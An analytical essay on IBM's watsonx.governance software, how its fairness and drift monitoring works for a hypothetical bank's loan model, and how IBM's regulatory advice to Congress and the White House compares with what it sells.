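# Arvind Krishna, watsonx.governance and IBM's business of selling AI governance

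## Krishna, watsonx and the market for AI governance software

watsonx.governance is a software product that IBM, the American technology company, sells to organisations that use artificial intelligence. It keeps an inventory of their AI models, collects documents about how each one works, and raises an alert when a model in use starts to show bias or lose accuracy. IBM announced it in May 2023 as one of three parts of watsonx, its AI platform for businesses. In the same year IBM executives asked the US Congress for rules on high-risk uses of AI, and asked it not to make AI developers apply for licences. Several of the duties they recommended, such as documentation and bias testing, are tasks that a buyer of watsonx.governance pays IBM to make easier.

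Arvind Krishna joined IBM in 1990 at its Thomas J. Watson Research Center. He became chief executive in April 2020 and chairman in January 2021, and still held both posts in November 2026, when Fortune published his column *IBM CEO* (2026). IBM sells software and consulting to organisations, many of them regulated banks, telephone companies, hospitals and public bodies. It concentrates on the largest, and Krishna told Millward (2026), in *IBM CEO Krishna*, that IBM would always be "very focused on the top 1,000" customers.

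### Why business customers hesitated

ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released at the end of 2022, showed millions of people what a large language model can do. These models are programs trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions and draft documents on request. Companies wanted the same abilities, but the models sometimes invent facts, and a bank that turns down a loan has to explain why. Just before the watsonx launch, Krishna told reporters that he saw "some caution with our enterprise clients", especially in regulated industries, VentureBeat reported.

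In November 2023, IBM gave a fuller list of reasons, including training data that nobody could check for fairness or accuracy and outputs that nobody could explain (IBM, 2023). Kareem Yusuf, who ran product management for IBM's software business, added that these risks were holding boards and chief executives back. IBM had also responded to worries about copyright that September, when it promised to bear the legal risk of intellectual property claims against customers for using IBM's generative AI, according to a New York Times summary that Kaitlyn Arnold posted on IBM's community site.

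Nearly all of this testimony comes from people with something to sell, as does a reseller's claim in CRN's *IBM Think 2023* (2023) that his customers were asking for more security guardrails than ChatGPT offered. IBM has made the argument since at least 2018, when its survey, reported by IoT Evolution World, found that 82 percent of enterprises were considering AI and 60 percent feared liability. In June 2026, IBM (2026) published another survey, in which two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. The worry is plausible and has probably been real all along, but none of these figures is an independent measure of its size.

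AI governance software helps an organisation list its AI systems, assess their risks, test them and keep records for auditors and regulators. The research firm Gartner published its first ranking of these platforms only in June 2026. *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™* (Ashoori and Byrd, 2026), which announced IBM's place in the ranking, described the market as "still taking shape".

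### Trust as a selling point

In the spring of 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google were competing for consumers, and IBM used its customers' caution to set itself apart. Krishna said that watsonx was "not for consumer use cases". Dario Gil, then IBM's head of research, called systems like ChatGPT "not ready for primetime" because they made up facts, according to Axios' *IBM's generative AI strike force*. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, said in Tyler Morning Telegraph's *IBM exec explains the difference between it and prominent AI competitors* that IBM wanted its clients to create their own AI and use it "in smart and trusted ways".

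Responsibility alone did little to set IBM apart. As Axios noted, OpenAI also advertised the risk analysis it did before releasing a model, and Google had drawn criticism for being too cautious with its research. IBM's openness to other companies' models seems to set it apart more. Customers could use watsonx with models from IBM or other companies, and RedMonk (2023), an analyst firm that counts IBM among its clients, concluded that IBM was placing its value in the infrastructure around the models. Governance software is the clearest example, since IBM can charge for supervising a model that a competitor built.

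IBM also had a reputation to repair. Its Watson system beat the champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, but the healthcare business IBM then built under the Watson name failed, and IBM sold it off in parts, as RedMonk recalled. *IBM Think 2023* (Millward, 2023) reported that Krishna conceded at the 2023 launch conference that IBM had been "wrong" in those years to assume its customers wanted a black box, a system whose decisions they could not inspect.

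### The launch, May to December 2023

IBM announced watsonx on 9 May 2023 at Think, its annual conference, in Orlando. IBM (2023) described three products in the launch release. watsonx.ai was a studio in which developers could train, adjust and run AI models, including IBM's own and thousands from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared models. watsonx.data stored and organised the data for that work. watsonx.governance was a toolkit for documenting models and detecting bias and drift, a change in a model's input data or accuracy once the model is in use. IBM expected to release the first two products in July and the governance toolkit "later this year".

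A week later, on 16 May, Montgomery testified before a Senate subcommittee on rules for AI. In her written statement, Montgomery (2023) mentioned watsonx, whose governance toolkit was not yet on sale, and cited the launch release in a footnote.

*IBM watsonx is now available to help meet enterprises' AI for business needs* (Yusuf, 2023) announced on 11 July that watsonx.ai and watsonx.data were available. More than 150 users, in industries from telecoms to banking, had tried the platform in test programmes. The governance toolkit was "coming later this year", but Yusuf already urged customers to govern their models from the outset.

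IBM announced the toolkit's release on 14 November. It called the product a "nutrition label" for AI and said it would cover models from other suppliers and open-source communities. Yusuf made new regulation an explicit part of the sales case, saying that the product's ability to turn regulations into policies a company could enforce would become more essential as AI rules took hold around the world. The analyst firm Futurum Group had made the same case that summer in *IBM watsonx.governance Tackles AI Risk Management*, where it counted more than 700 proposed AI regulations worldwide and judged that most companies did not understand how to comply.

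ITPro's *IBM’s watsonx.governance promises to build trust in generative AI* gave the product's release date as 5 December. IBM's own notice, *watsonx.governance is now available* (Plowden, 2023), is stamped 10:49 pm on 4 December, so time zones may explain the difference. The first release offered only a single cloud plan, with a model inventory, automatic alerts at thresholds the customer could set, and a way to govern language models and older predictive models together.

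### What Krishna said, and what he left to others

Krishna said little about the governance product. In his statement for the launch release, he said that foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, made AI more "scalable, affordable, and efficient" to deploy, and that clients would keep control of their data. The statement did not mention governance. His keynote was about "a massive moment of technological advancement" (SiliconANGLE, 2023), and he talked to IBM's business partners about the cost of labour and about data scattered across departments.

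The job of explaining watsonx.governance fell to Krishna's executives. Rob Thomas, IBM's chief commercial officer, told reporters that a customer could connect any model to the software and find out where the model's data had come from. Yusuf, the product chief, argued publicly for the product in July and again in November.

Krishna told reporters that anyone who calls a large AI model explainable "is not being completely truthful". He said such a model cannot set out its reasoning as a student would in a humanities class, but a company can disclose what data went into it, and third parties can measure whether its answers show bias by gender, age or postcode. In its launch release, however, IBM promised documentation for "transparent and explainable outcomes". The two statements are consistent only if "explainable" means that a company can account for what goes into a model and what comes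 out. By Krishna's account, customers could not expect to learn why a model reached a given answer.

Krishna was more outspoken about policy. At the launch he said that the American debate on AI regulation "has been lagging", and he claimed credit for IBM's help in drafting the European Union's coming rules. Later in 2023 he wrote an article that urged Congress to regulate AI and recommended watsonx as a platform with governance "at every level". In the August 2026 interview he still appealed to trust, but his argument had shifted. After asking "who do you want to trust?", he talked about IBM's money and staying power and about defence against cyberattacks.

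### Older parts under a new name

Most of what IBM sold as watsonx.governance had a predecessor. In August 2018, IBM researchers proposed a standard document, called a FactSheet, to accompany any AI service (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, *FactSheets*, 2018). They modelled it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard and reports its own tests. An AI FactSheet would record a service's purpose, data, tests, performance and security. The supplier could add results later but could not remove any.

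Arnold and colleagues did not want to leave the choice of tests to suppliers, who might pick conditions that made their service look good. But they proposed that FactSheets be voluntary at first, and warned that compulsory outside checks based on immature requirements could stifle a young industry. Almost five years before watsonx, these IBM researchers also made a commercial case alongside the ethical one. They argued that easily read FactSheets would give suppliers a competitive advantage by winning customers' trust, and would help with compliance in regulated industries.

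A month after that proposal, on 19 September 2018, IBM (2018) introduced a cloud service that checked a model's decisions for bias as the model made them. It worked with models from rival systems, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, so supervising other companies' AI was not new in 2023 either. IBM also released a free toolkit, AI Fairness 360. According to IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360*, the first version included measures of bias, nine algorithms that researchers across the field had developed for reducing it, and worked examples, one of them on credit scoring. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) wrote in *AI Fairness 360*, a paper of 3 October, that the toolkit's main aim was to move fairness research into industrial use.

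FactSheets took longer to reach customers. On 9 December 2020, Dobrin (2020) announced that IBM would build automated FactSheets into its data platform, Cloud Pak for Data, during 2021, and compared them to nutrition labels on food. By 21 September 2022, IBM (2022) was advertising a webcast about a fuller product, IBM AI Governance. According to IBM's *Introducing IBM AI Governance*, the product automatically captured facts about models, monitored the models after release and tracked their risks. IBM's *AI Factsheets for Cloud Pak for Data* describes its core as three existing services: AI Factsheets for the records, OpenPages for risk management and Watson OpenScale for monitoring.

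IBM therefore had a governance product on sale before ChatGPT appeared. About a week after the chatbot's release, Dinesh Nirmal, an IBM software executive, used its sudden popularity to introduce that product in IBM's *The importance of governance* (2022). IBM then moved the older parts into the watsonx.governance brand. IBM's *AI Factsheets* now lists the service it documents under a watsonx.governance licence, and IBM's *AI Governance* presented watsonx.governance as a "next generation" toolkit while still recommending the earlier services. In 2023 IBM mainly extended the product to language models, with measures for harmful language and for the handling of personal information.

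### The product and the policy position

IBM's advice to lawmakers also predates watsonx. IBM favors what it calls precision regulation, which sets rules for particular uses of AI according to their risk instead of regulating the technology itself. Under the version in IBM (2023), companies would assess each system for potential harm and document high-risk uses in detail. Fortune (2020) reported IBM's proposals on 21 January 2020, when Ginni Rometty was still chief executive, so Krishna inherited the position.

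IBM opposed a licensing regime, in which a developer would need government permission to build or release certain AI models. Krishna objected in 2023 that licences would risk regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the firms they exist to govern. He argued that licences would raise costs and entrench a few powerful companies at the expense of smaller and open-source developers.

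The same suspicion can apply to IBM. A law that requires companies to assess, document and test their AI gives them a reason to buy software for the job, and IBM sells that software. People at IBM have been fairly open about the connection. In a 2021 article, Dobrin and Montgomery promoted FactSheets and repeated the call for precision regulation. After Montgomery's Senate testimony, a post on IBM's community site said that many of her points could be "managed and addressed with watsonx.governance".

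The order of events does not show whether IBM's policy advice and its product came from conviction, commercial interest, or both. IBM was offering bias detection to businesses sixteen months before it published its proposals of January 2020, which might suggest that the product drove the policy. But its researchers had argued for documentation and standard tests a month before that service came out. A company that sincerely believed AI needed records and tests would build tools for them and recommend them to Congress, but so would one that wanted customers for such tools.

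## What watsonx.governance does and how well such tools measure

A hypothetical bank wants a model to approve or refuse personal loans, and it follows the steps in IBM's documentation for watsonx.governance. For much of the process, people fill in forms and review one another's entries, and the software keeps the results in one place. The automatic measurements matter most after release, when the bank uses the model to decide real loan applications.

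### A loan model from request to audit

The manager who wants the model first registers a use case, a record of the business problem and the models the bank builds to solve it. She gives it a name, an owner and a risk level, and files it in an inventory her colleagues can search. IBM's *Setting up an AI use case* gives "High" as a suitable risk level for a model that processes sensitive personal data, but the bank sets the level under its own policies.

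If the bank also licenses OpenPages, IBM's risk management software, the procedure is more formal. According to IBM's instructions, the manager names the departments that must review the request and can link it to the applicable regulations. She also completes a questionnaire that leads to a risk score. IBM supplies an AI risk atlas, a catalogue of known dangers, although IBM's *Governing assets with watsonx.governance* calls it "not meant as a prescriptive tool". The score's reliability depends on the answers, so if nobody at the bank has noticed that postcodes in its lending data are a rough guide to ethnicity, the questionnaire is unlikely to reveal it.

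Once the reviewers approve the use case, a data scientist builds the model and attaches it to the record. According to IBM, the software then fills in the model's AI FactSheet with training information, input and output formats, and figures for quality, fairness and drift, and updates it as the model moves towards release. It does this only for models that somebody has chosen to track. IBM's *Setting up AI governance* explains that if the bank built its model outside IBM's data platform, an administrator must first switch on a setting for external models.

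Before release, a validator tests the model and a risk officer decides whether to approve it. The use case passes through seventeen statuses, from "Draft" to "Decommissioned". IBM advises the bank to reject a model that misses its performance thresholds. However, users can change a status by hand, and IBM lets a customer combine several of the roles. An "approved" status therefore proves that someone with the right access approved the model, but an auditor still has to check whether the same person built it.

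After release, Watson OpenScale, the monitoring component, compares the model's results with limits the bank has set. Drift might appear if the bank trained the model in good economic times and a recession then changed who applies for loans. To monitor fairness, the bank specifies which outcome is favourable, which group is at risk of bias and which group to compare it with. The software recalculates the fairness score every hour from the most recent decisions, and the bank chooses how many to include. If no new applications arrive, the score doesn't change, according to IBM's *Calculating fairness*.

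When a score falls below its limit, the bank can turn on "active debiasing", which changes the model's output in real time, or send the model back for revision. IBM also suggests updating the thresholds "if appropriate based on regulation change or revised expectations", and withdrawing the model if it still falls short. Updating the thresholds may be reasonable, but it means that an alert can disappear either because the bank improved the model or because it moved the limit.

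The bank exports a PDF for the auditor. The full version includes all the facts about the use case and its models, but an administrator can change which fields a report contains. The auditor can use the file to confirm that the bank registered the model and that someone approved it, and to see whether its scores crossed the bank's limits. It doesn't show whether the questionnaire answers were true, whether the limits were sensible, or whether the bank has other, unregistered models.

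### How the fairness score works

IBM's *Fairness evaluations* lists ten fairness metrics. The simplest is the disparate impact ratio:

disparate impact ratio = rate of favourable outcomes in the monitored group ÷ rate of favourable outcomes in the reference group

Suppose that the monitored group is women, the reference group is men, and the bank is choosing between two models.

| | Men approved | Women approved | Disparate impact ratio | Women's refusal rate ÷ men's |
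|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 42% | 0.70 | 1.45 |
| Model B | 98% | 92% | 0.94 | 4.00 |

At the common threshold of 0.8, Model A triggers an alert and Model B passes easily. But Model B refuses 8% of women and 2% of men, so a woman is four times as likely as a man to be refused a loan. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) pointed out in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that the ratio changes when one counts refusals instead of approvals. Both counts are correct, so the bank has to decide which difference matters.

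The 0.8 figure comes from the four-fifths rule in the hiring guidelines that US agencies issued in 1978. If an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group, the agencies generally treat that as evidence of discrimination. Watkins and colleagues objected that programmers had turned this rough screening test into a definition of disparate impact, which is a body of law. They wrote that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and they found no evidence that the rule had been adopted outside employment. In lending, a regulator may instead ask the bank to prove that it chose the least discriminatory model that still serves its business.

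The bank's figures illustrate the point about significance. If only 50 men and 50 women had applied, Model A would have approved 30 men and 21 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between 7% and 11% of the time, depending on the test, so the evidence of bias would be weak. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance would almost never produce a gap as large as Model B's. Yet the four-fifths rule flags Model A in the small sample and passes Model B in the large one. The software lets the bank set a minimum sample size, which helps it avoid flagging gaps based on too few applicants but doesn't help it catch gaps like Model B's.

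IBM's monitor also uses a second method, which can give a very different answer. It copies each woman's application, changes the sex to male and sends the copy to the model, then does the reverse for the men. It adds each copy to the group for its new sex before comparing the two groups. If 100 men and 100 women apply, with Model A's approval rates, and the model does not use sex in its decisions, changing the sex alters no decision. Each enlarged group then contains the same 200 applications apart from sex, the model approves 102 in each, and the ratio is 1.00.

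This second method can show whether the model reacts to sex itself, but it misses a model that disadvantages women through something else, such as employment gaps. IBM offers a separate check for indirect bias, which looks for features that stand in for a missing one. IBM's example is the profession "student", which suggests a younger applicant. Staff at the bank need to know which of these calculations produced the number they see.

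Some of IBM's instructions misinterpret the scores. *Disparate impact evaluation metric*, last updated in May 2025, gives 0.0 as the best possible score and as a sign that both groups have equal odds. Under IBM's formula, equality gives 1.0, and a score of 0.0 would mean that the bank had approved no women. For another metric, which subtracts the men's approval rate from the women's, IBM interprets a negative result as a benefit to the monitored group, when it means the opposite. IBM's *Applying fairness testing to AutoAI experiments* explains the disparate impact ratio correctly. These errors don't suggest that the software miscalculates, but an employee who trusted the wrong page could read a score backwards.

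Most of the other metrics compare errors, such as the share of good borrowers the model refuses in each group. These metrics may be closer to what people mean by fairness in lending, but they are hard to calculate because a bank seldom learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

### The World Privacy Forum's review

In December 2023, the month watsonx.governance went on sale, the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, published *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a review of AI governance tools. It covered 18 tools from governments and international bodies, including a Canadian self-assessment and testing software from Singapore. Seven of them mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three methods that researchers had criticised. These were the use of the four-fifths rule to measure AI, and SHAP and LIME, which try to explain a model's decision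 by estimating how much each input contributed to it.

VentureBeat reported that 38% of the tools contained "faulty fixes", which makes the finding sound stronger than it was. Kaye and Dixon counted mentions, so the seven included Chile's procurement terms, which mentioned LIME as a possible explanation tool, and a US Government Accountability Office framework, which gave AI Fairness 360, IBM's free toolkit, as an example of guidance. The review did not show that any of the seven had produced a wrong result.

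The criticism of the methods themselves is better supported. SHAP and LIME approximate a complicated model with a simpler one, and LIME can give a different explanation of the same decision each time someone runs it. Andrews reports in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* that an OECD official agreed with the review's concerns but said her organisation could not vet every entry in its catalogue, which was one of the seven tools.

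Kaye and Dixon noted that IBM had donated AI Fairness 360 to a Linux Foundation body in 2020. They objected to only one of the toolkit's algorithms, the Disparate Impact Remover, because its documentation cites 2015 research that based a measure of disparate impact on the 80% benchmark. Watkins and colleagues had already found the same benchmark in the toolkit's tutorials. They also argued that the remover encourages the misconception that altering the data until the ratio meets the benchmark cures discrimination.

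AI Fairness 360 and watsonx.governance are different products, so only some of these findings apply to watsonx.governance. The 38% figure does not, because the 18 tools included no commercial governance platform. The criticism of the Disparate Impact Remover does not apply either, since IBM's fairness documentation for watsonx.governance does not mention that method. The review also criticized many tools for having little documentation, whereas IBM publishes its formulas at length, although they contain mistakes.

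The objection to the four-fifths rule also applies to watsonx.governance. One of its metrics, the "impact score", has the same formula as the disparate impact ratio and a lower bound of 0.8, and IBM illustrates the ratio with a credit model, although the rule comes from hiring. In IBM's defence, customers can set their own thresholds. The warnings about SHAP and LIME would apply to any bank that relied on those techniques to explain its refusals. The question that Watkins and colleagues raised about the remover also applies to active debiasing, because a better score after an adjustment does not prove that the bank is treating people more fairly.

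### Language models and agents

Suppose the bank now adds a chatbot to answer borrowers' questions. Approval rates can't be used to judge free text, so watsonx.governance instead tracks the prompt template, which is the set of instructions the bank sends with each customer's question. It can also warn the bank when answers contain abusive language or personal information. For language models, the fairness metrics apply only when the model sorts text into categories.

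At first these monitors mostly reported problems after they happened. In October 2025 IBM added guardrails that filter personal information and irrelevant or off-topic content, according to its *What's new for watsonx as a Service*. In December it let customers use Granite Guardian, an AI model, to filter out answers unfaithful to their source material. IBM (2026) described guardrails that customers could define once and reuse to block or mask risky responses. These filters go beyond monitoring, because a blocked answer doesn't harm the person who asked. But filters can make mistakes too, and when one misses a bad answer, the bank's records may show nothing wrong.

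When IBM added support for prompt templates that take a chat as input, in December 2025, customers could evaluate them only in a production deployment space. The software also could not compare a chatbot's answers with reference answers. A bank that wanted to test its chatbot thoroughly before release would have needed another method.

AI agents are harder to supervise. An agent uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps and may operate other software, for instance to collect an applicant's payslips and update a file. In June 2025 IBM announced that developers could build evaluation points into an agent to measure, among other things, whether its answers were relevant and faithful to their sources. The same release included preloaded regulations, such as the EU's AI Act, that customers could match against their own uses of AI.

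IBM expected to add a risk assessment for new agents and audit trails on 27 June. Its release notes for the cloud service list a risk questionnaire for new agents on 12 December, along with live monitoring of agents built in watsonx Orchestrate, another IBM product. The questionnaire covers the agent and its underlying model, without considering any particular use. That is a sensible first check, but the bank would still need to assess the use, because an agent that is harmless when it books meetings could do serious damage when it moves money.

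The most ambitious addition is the Governance Graph, which maps the connections between an organisation's AI systems, their risks, the controls on those risks and the rules behind the controls. Futurum Research's *The Governance Gap* (2026) explains why an inventory is not enough. An inventory shows only that a bank has a particular language model. If the supplier withdraws that model, the bank also needs to know which agents depend on it, which tasks those agents perform and which controls the change affects.

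The product also uses AI to turn regulations and company policies into controls. If the bank's policy forbids the chatbot from revealing account numbers, watsonx.governance can create a control, pass it to the system that runs the chatbot and collect evidence that the control is in place. The bank must still test the control to find out whether it catches every account number.

Futurum Research credits the graph with "real-time visibility across every platform", including AI that nobody has registered. According to the same paper, the feature that discovers unregistered AI would cover only Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud platforms at launch, with others to follow. The paper is largely about IBM's product but reports no tests of it, and the Futurum Group discloses that it advises and consults for companies named in the paper. The paper is therefore weak evidence of how well the graph works,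 though it is useful for understanding what IBM intends the graph to do.

### Whether anyone has tested the tools

Most tools of this kind come without evidence that they work. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, searched Google Scholar and Scopus and collected the top 100 papers for each combination of search terms, which gave them 1,313 papers after removing duplicates. They kept tools that gave concrete instructions and made clear who should use them or at what stage, and added others from five earlier reviews, for a total of 226. Only 82 of these (36.3%) offered evidence that their makers had checked whether they were usable or effective.

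The researchers set a low standard for validation, accepting even a hypothetical case study, but they looked only at what accompanied each tool and so did not count later tests by others. They also left out tools available only on special request. The percentage therefore measures how often makers present evidence, and the share of tools that work could be higher or lower.

IBM does fairly well by this standard. Kuehnert and colleagues list IBM's AI Fairness 360, FactSheets and Watson Studio (software for building models) among the validated tools, and cite Watson Studio as an example of a real-world pilot. But these tools are related to watsonx.governance or part of it, so the results do not transfer to the whole product. Evidence that a FactSheet is a practical form also does not show that a bank's completed FactSheet is accurate.

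The review also found that only about a quarter of the validated tools dealt with monitoring after release, which is much of what watsonx.governance does. That makes the product more useful than a toolkit that stops at testing. But even good monitoring of a model may miss what people do with its output. Kuehnert and colleagues mention research on a child abuse hotline, where staff made different decisions from the same algorithmic output. At the bank, a loan officer might overrule the model's refusals for some applicants but not others, and a monitor that examined only the model's decisions would not detect this.

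No independent test of watsonx.governance seems to have been published, though one would not be especially hard to design. Researchers could give the software some sound models and some with known faults, such as a hidden bias against one group or a gradual loss of accuracy, and measure how many of the faulty ones it caught, how quickly, and how often it flagged a sound one. To test the discovery feature, which is newer, they could hide unregistered AI systems in a company's network and count how many it found.

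## IBM's requests to lawmakers compared with its product

Under the rules IBM recommended to Congress in 2023, a bank would have to assess a loan model's risks, document the model, test it for bias and keep monitoring it. These duties closely match much of what a bank does with watsonx.governance. Most of IBM's other requests have no counterpart in the software, and the overlap has shrunk since February 2025, when IBM asked the White House to keep impact assessments voluntary.

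### Five duties, and what IBM sells for each

IBM set out the duties in January 2020 in *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, who ran IBM's policy unit. IBM wanted every company that provides or owns an AI system to estimate the harm it could do, given its purpose, how automated it is and how heavily people rely on it. The other duties would grow with the risk. For a high-risk use, the company would have to assess the system in detail and keep records that an auditor could check.

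In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, Montgomery (2023) gave senators a similar list. She compared AI to a wrench, which can assemble a desk or build an airplane, and said the rules for desks and airplanes depend on their use, not on the wrench. By that reasoning, a system that helps decide on credit, housing or jobs needs stricter rules than a chatbot that recommends restaurants.

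| Duty | IBM in 2020 | Montgomery in May 2023 | What IBM sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk | Every system, in detail if high-risk | Compulsory impact assessments for higher-risk uses | Risk questionnaires and scores |
| Document and explain the model | Records of training data, and explanations of important decisions | Disclosure of training data, development and performance | AI FactSheets |
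| Test for bias | Before and after release | Bias tests for high-risk uses, then continual monitoring | Fairness and drift monitoring |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Depending on the risk | For certain uses | No matching feature on the product page |
| Appoint an AI ethics official | Yes | Yes, along with an ethics board | Consulting |

IBM's consultants help companies meet the requested requirements for an AI ethics official and an ethics board. When IBM announced watsonx.governance in November 2023, it advertised the consultants' skill in setting up AI ethics boards. The only requested duty that IBM has no product or service for is telling people that they are dealing with AI, which a bank can do with a line of text above its chat window.

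Much of this overlap was probably unavoidable, because almost any list of precautions for high-risk AI includes risk assessment, documentation and testing. A request for something only IBM could supply would have been more suspicious. Montgomery mentioned FactSheets as an example of good practice but did not ask Congress to require them or any other IBM format.

She said that deployers, the organisations that put an AI system to use, should do the monitoring. IBM's customers are mostly deployers. A bank that bought its loan model from another supplier would still have to retest the model for as long as the bank used it, and IBM designed watsonx.governance to do that retesting.

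One duty IBM proposed became easier to meet between 2020 and 2023. In 2020, Hagemann and Leclerc wanted any AI system that makes important decisions about people to be able to explain how and why it reached a particular conclusion. Large language models cannot reliably do that, as Krishna told reporters at the watsonx launch. A week later, Montgomery asked developers for technical information about how they built a model, what data they used and how well it performed, all of which a company can put in a FactSheet. Read strictly, the 2020 wording might have kept large language models out of lending decisions, and by May 2023 IBM was preparing to sell such models.

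### Where the policy texts and the sales material meet

Montgomery told the senators to think of FactSheets as "similar to AI nutrition information labels". IBM had already promoted FactSheets with that comparison before watsonx, so Montgomery was repeating IBM's product marketing. Six months after the testimony, IBM used the comparison again to announce watsonx.governance.

In a 2023 article, Krishna asked Congress and the administration to regulate high-risk uses of AI, hold its creators and deployers accountable, and not license its development. He then turned to IBM's own conduct and recommended watsonx. A version for Philippine readers appeared on 10 October as Inquirer Business' *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI* (2023). It addressed "policy leaders" instead of Congress and left out a passage on American liability law, but it kept the paragraph on watsonx. The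 article evidently served as publicity as well as advice, although executives who write opinion pieces often mention what their companies sell.

Krishna's comments on government purchasing relate more directly to IBM's business. In *IBM CEO Welcomes US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, he praised President Biden's October 2023 order for its focus on the AI that federal agencies use and buy, and wrote that the government's "massive purchasing power can set the bar for adopting trustworthy AI". Two weeks later IBM announced watsonx.governance for "Businesses & Governments". FedScoop's *IBM envisions government, private sector uses for new AI ‘nutrition label’ tool* reported IBM's claim that the product would help them meet anticipated rules on transparency and safety. If agencies insist on well-documented AI, they and their suppliers have a reason to buy documentation software.

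### Krishna's case against licences

Krishna began his argument against licensing with semiconductors. He wrote that the United States has never licensed the invention of new chips and instead regulates when, where and how people use them. Washington does require licences to export some advanced chips, but these control where finished chips may go, so they fit his distinction between invention and use.

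He then argued that licences would raise costs and "cement the market power of a few players". He did not explain how, but an application takes lawyers, tests and time, which a large company can supply more easily than a start-up. An open-source model that hundreds of volunteers have modified may have no obvious applicant. The few companies that did obtain licences would become the regulator's main source of expertise and would have every reason to keep the entry requirements high, which could lead to regulatory capture. Politico, which interviewed Krishna that October, noted that he was breaking with Microsoft and other competitors.

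The argument is weaker against dangers that do not depend on how a company chooses to use a model. A banking regulator can order a bank to stop using a faulty loan model, but it can do little about a criminal who downloads a model that is good at breaking into computer networks, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

IBM's answer to this objection has changed. In IBM's *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), a February filing that Montgomery signed, the company told the White House's science office that the risks of openly released models were poorly defined and lacked robust evidence. By April 2026 Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and IBM (2026) accepted that "the risks are real". It concluded that powerful models needed more openness, because broad scrutiny had made open software secure. That is a good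 argument about software with flaws that outsiders can find and fix, but it is less convincing about a model that does what a criminal wants.

IBM's opposition to licences did little for its sales of governance software. Applicants would need documents, risk assessments and test results, so a company interested only in selling compliance tools might have welcomed licensing. IBM had other business reasons to object, since it sold watsonx partly on the freedom to mix models from different suppliers. If licensing left only a few models on the market, customers would have fewer models to choose from and supervise.

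### Liability without a new liability law

In the Politico interview, Krishna said that legal liability for what one creates "tends to create a lot more accountability". He wanted developers to answer for flaws in their systems and deployers to answer for misuse. He admitted this view "doesn't probably make me very popular".

Four months earlier, Senator Richard Durbin had asked Montgomery whether AI needed a new liability framework, as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had testified. Montgomery (2023) answered in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* that it did not. She expected existing common law, which judges develop case by case, to settle most of the questions.

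The two statements fit together if Krishna was mainly arguing against immunity. Both he and Montgomery opposed extending to AI the protection of Section 230, the US law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Krishna's examples, an employer that discriminates using AI and a developer whose financial algorithm promotes fraud, also involve conduct that is already illegal. He did not explain how lawmakers should enforce the accountability he wanted, so his call for liability was less radical than it sounded.

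In her written answers, Montgomery narrowed IBM's request further. She asked for regulatory agencies to enforce any new AI rules, without a private right of action that would let individuals sue. Suppose Congress had required impact assessments on those terms, and a bank skipped one before its model refused a woman a loan. She could still sue under existing lending discrimination law, but only a regulator could punish the bank for the missing assessment. If the agency had few staff, the bank might reasonably risk skipping the assessment, and it would then have less need of software to prove it had done one.

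Liability would also have cost IBM less than it would have cost some of its competitors. Krishna acknowledged that IBM would face legal risk but called it limited, partly because IBM mainly built models for other companies, which had a financial interest in obeying the law. A much wider range of people could use ChatGPT or Meta's Llama 2.

In a 2020 IBM proposal, Hagemann and Leclerc suggested that governments give some protection from liability to companies that follow recognised standards and obtain certification. This "safe harbor" is compatible with Krishna's later position, since he objected to a broad shield that would apply whether or not a company had taken reasonable care. It would also have given any company that feared a lawsuit a reason to pay for evidence of compliance, so it is probably the IBM proposal that would have helped a product like watsonx.governance most. Neither Montgomery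 in her testimony nor Krishna in his article repeated it.

### From compulsory to voluntary assessments

Montgomery also requested federal preemption in her written answers, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter. A single national rule would be simpler for IBM and its customers, but it would remove one reason to buy governance software, which is the difficulty of complying with many different state laws. IBM's sales case relies partly on such complexity. According to its table of contents, IBM's guide to the product discusses the growing complexity of regulation in the first chapter and introduces the software in the second.

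By February 2025, IBM had made preemption a priority. In its filing to the White House, IBM warned that state bills, however well-intentioned, could "wreak havoc on America's domestic AI industry". Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) listed preemption among the recurring themes in the technology industry's submissions.

IBM's position on risk assessments changed more than its position on documentation. In 2023 Montgomery said that Congress should require companies to assess higher-risk uses and attest that they had. In the 2025 filing IBM proposed "voluntary impact assessments (not mandatory third-party audits)", along with bias testing and openness about the results. It still accepted "light touch requirements" for transparency and documentation, which FactSheets help companies meet, and it wanted companies to tell people when they were dealing with AI and what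 data had trained it.

The 2025 position looks less like a reversal in light of what Hagemann and Leclerc wrote in 2020. They said companies could test for bias by following agreed standards, without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements", and they wanted certification to be voluntary. IBM made its firmest demands in 2023, when a Senate subcommittee was looking for rules to write. It made softer ones in 2025 to an administration that it praised for wanting the right policies for American leadership. Companies usually ask for what they think they can get, so neither set of demands is a reliable guide to what IBM's executives believed.

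The texts are evidence against the simple explanation that IBM shaped its advice to sell more governance software. A company doing that would probably have favoured compulsory audits and had little reason to fight a patchwork of state laws. IBM opposed both. However, IBM also develops and uses AI, and lighter regulation could save it more than the extra software sales would bring in. Comparing the texts can show which requests match the product and which came first. Finding out why IBM made them would require other evidence, such as internal emails or sales forecasts that its lobbyists had seen.

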